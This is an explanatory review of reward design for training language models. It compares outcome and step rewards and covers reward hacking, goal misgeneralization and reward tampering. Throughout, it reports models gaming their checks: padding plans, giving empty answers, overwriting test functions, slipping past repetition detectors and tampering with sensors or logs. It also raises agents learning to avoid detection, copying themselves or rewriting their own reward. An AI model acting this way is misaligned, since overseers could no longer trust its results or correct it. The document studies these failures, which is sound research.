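DeepSeek objected to learned judges, whether they score steps or whole answers, although its decision is often taken as support for outcome rewards. For general conversation, where no rule can check the answer, it still used a learned reward for whole answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

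In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured learning speed and reward hacking in the same runs. They trained a judge on OpenAI's human labels of solution steps and used it to train three small language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They compared this with an outcome reward for correct answers, and with a mixture of the two in which only a tenth of the problems had answers to check.

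With the judge's scores added up in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. The judge gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, and the sum grew with each such step, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing:

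$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{up to the worst step,}\\ 0 & \text{after it.}\end{cases}$$

Extra good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward. With this change, the process-rewarded model reached the same accuracy as the outcome-rewarded one in about 30 per cent of the training steps. But at step 270 its real accuracy fell sharply while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The judge reads an answer in order, so it gave these openings high scores before it could register that no solution followed. Reward hacking eventually appeared in every run that relied on the judge alone.

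The table gives the average benchmark scores of the best saved version from each run, so the process-only figures don't include the later damage.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| Process only (minimum) | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Process, with answers for a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 |

The mixed reward trained stably and scored highest. For the mathematics model, almost all of its lead comes from one small competition set, where it scored 82.5 and the other two rewards scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, the three rewards are within a point of each other on average. For the general model, the lead is spread more evenly.

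Other studies found similar exploits. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained only on a step judge's scores earned nearly perfect scores while their accuracy did not change, and 43 per cent of the gain in reward came from style. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that the exploit depended on how the step scores were combined. When the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward, the model wrote more and more steps. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps led it to write the whole solution as one step.

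Developers can repair some of this by making step rewards conditional on the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that counts the reward for reasoning only if the program works when it runs. A model then can't earn anything from plausible steps alone, but it can still earn the full reward by gaming the test. Rewards computed by a fixed formula can also fail. Training with the dense column-selection reward left a database system worse than before.

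### Proxies in the outcome check

Removing the step rewards leaves the outcome check, which is usually also a proxy. For example, tests are used as a proxy for working code, and a matching answer for sound reasoning.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026) made the most direct comparison of sparse and dense rewards on this point in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole. The model could write its own version of the function that runs the tests, and so pass without solving the problem. The sparse reward was all or nothing, while the dense one was proportional to the number of tests passed. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training problems in different orders.

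Hacking took over slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end, the levels of hacking were nearly the same, and the models trained on the dense reward were only slightly better at solving problems honestly. In two runs with the dense reward, the answers suddenly became so long that all of them hit the length limit. The researchers did not see this with the all-or-nothing reward.

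The similar end levels make sense because a model that replaces the test function can get full marks under either reward. The dense reward lengthened the time from the first hack to widespread hacking but didn't delay the first hack. Wong and colleagues found that early hacks received a smaller boost under the dense reward, which they attribute to the higher average reward of the other attempts.

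This can happen because GRPO, the training method they used, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts earns 1 by hacking and the other 15 earn nothing, the hack scores 3.9. If five of the others earn 0.6 for partial success, five earn 0.3 and five earn nothing, the hack scores 2.3. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly and also earn 1, while the rest earn nothing, the hack scores 0.9.

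A sparse reward on hard problems could therefore make hacking worse, because the hack may be the only attempt that gets any reward. *Kevin* (2025) gives this explanation for hacking by a model that learned to write fast programs for graphics processors. The task was to improve on a reference program, but a small model often copied it. Since the model seldom wrote a correct program of its own, the copies were probably the only attempts with a positive reward, and training strongly reinforced them. The researchers switched to a more capable starting model, but it still left the parts most worth improving unchanged, so they then had to tighten the check, giving zero reward to any answer that used the ready-made functions.

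Exploits of outcome checks also occur in the environments that companies use for their own products. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then on production coding environments. Once the model had learned to hack the environments, its behaviour also got worse on all six of their misalignment tests. The study shows that the damage from a faulty outcome check can spread well beyond the task. Because the documents helped the model learn to hack, we can't infer from the study how often hacking would begin without them.

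Mathematics has more reliable checks, but an answer can be correct for the wrong reasons. When Uesato and colleagues' models answered correctly, the outcome-trained one had used faulty reasoning more often than the imitation-trained one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests a cause for similar behaviour on science questions. When only the final answer counts, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up, and a lucky search earns the same reward as a derivation. The paper offers this as a conjecture and does not test it by training a model.

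Checks can also accept answers that are correct but badly written. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs with mixed rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these answers zero reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

A sparse reward offers little protection against proxies if the outcome check is a learned model. In *ScalePRM*, a model was trained only on a judge's score for the whole answer. It tried the given problem, then added another problem that was already solved, and the judge gave the answer full marks.

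Even an outcome reward without tests or judges can be wrong if it weights the possible results badly. In one of the driving papers that Knox reviews, a car gains 1 for getting through an intersection and loses 10 for a collision, with a small penalty for each step. If we ignore the step penalty, driving on has a higher expected return than waiting whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 11. Almost nobody would accept that risk, even though the reward that favors it is nearly sparse and depends only on results.

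### The right reward and the wrong goal

A learner can also go wrong when the reward is exactly right. In the platform game *CoinRun*, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In experiments published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still ran capably to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

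In the training levels, any given policy earns the same return whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching the right-hand end. This ambiguity therefore doesn't come from sparsity. A denser reward would not easily have removed it, because rewarding the agent for getting closer to the coin would also have favoured moving right at almost every step. Placing the coin in different positions does help, because the agent then can't earn the reward just by running right.

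Prakash and Buvanesh's language model was also rewarded correctly, but it learned a similar shortcut, checking only two branches of a graph. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study made a comparable mistake when they designed rewards, many of which worked only when the food and water were close together.

*Reward Function Design*, an essay on AI safety, explains why the reward may correct an agent too late. An agent that plans ahead chooses between plans using its learned estimates of value, not the reward itself. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they can differ in the new situations that new plans often lead to. The reward can correct the estimates only after the agent has carried out the plan. That delay is acceptable if the agent misses a coin, but not if it copies itself to another computer or rewrites its own reward.

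The essay also argues that any reward based only on visible behaviour has a related weakness. A penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so it is equally a penalty for getting caught. The agent may learn to avoid detection rather than to be honest. Adding action terms doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who approves or rejects actions also sees only visible behaviour. The argument is mainly about future systems that learn more like brains do, and the essay supports it with reasoning and human examples, not experiments.

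### Reading the state

A designer may want a reward $R(s)$ that depends on the true state $s$, but a program can compute only $R(o(s))$, where $o(s)$ is what the sensors or files report. The learner may be able to change the report without changing the world as intended. The heating controller is meant to earn 1 for every minute the room is at 20 degrees, but it earns 1 for every minute the thermometer reads 20. If it also runs a small heater near the thermometer, it can collect the full reward in a cold room.

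Everitt and colleagues analysed this problem in 2019 under the name reward tampering. They distinguished changing the program that computes the reward from changing the information the program receives. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted reward as the proxy. They note that a reward could in principle rule out all tampering if the state captured its effects. In practice, the learner may also be able to alter the record of those effects, like the assistant that could edit the access log.

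Programming tasks make tampering easy because the model's answer and the tests often run in the same place. The model in the 2026 coding comparison replaced the function that ran the tests instead of finding a weak test. Tampering may also develop from simpler exploits, such as flattering the user. Anthropic describes research in a controlled setting on how this can happen in principle.

A sparse reward doesn't protect the measurement from tampering. It may even make tampering easier, because the learner has to falsify only one reading at the end instead of many along the way. No experiment here tests that possibility directly, and a dense reward from a single sensor would be no safer.

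The drawback of banning action terms is clearest here, because the ban rules out both the tampering penalty that worked in the grid world and the approval that kept MONA's agent from blocking the camera. But a learned model that judges actions is open to the exploits described above.

### What sparsity removes, leaves and may worsen

Rewarding only the result removes the proxies that a designer would otherwise add to speed up learning. The boat gets no reward for circling, and the language model gets none for writing extra steps. Potential-based shaping also keeps the best policy unchanged, without making the reward sparse, but learned step judges and most hand-written bonuses can change it.

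Sparse outcome rewards don't fix faulty outcome checks, misleading training environments or exposed sensors. In the coding comparison, training with sparse and dense rewards ended with almost the same amount of hacking because both rewards relied on the same tests. Leaving action terms out of the reward doesn't fix these problems either, and it removes one way to penalise tampering.

Sparse rewards may also make exploitation more likely when honest success is so rare that an exploit supplies most of the reward. The arithmetic of GRPO and the experience with *Kevin* both support this, but the coding comparison found only a small delay under the dense reward, which could have been chance. The effect probably depends on how often the model can earn partial credit honestly.

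Few studies measure learning speed and hacking in the same runs. OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments measured the slowdown from a sparse reward but did not count exploits. Its *CoastRunners* report describes an exploit but includes no run rewarded only for finishing. Cheng and colleagues' study is the main exception. Their runs on the mathematics models lasted 500 steps, so a model that needed 30 per cent as many steps would have caught up with the outcome-trained one by about step 150, before hacking began at step 270. A designer could keep most of that speed by stopping training before hacking begins, but would need some reliable outcome checks to know when to stop.
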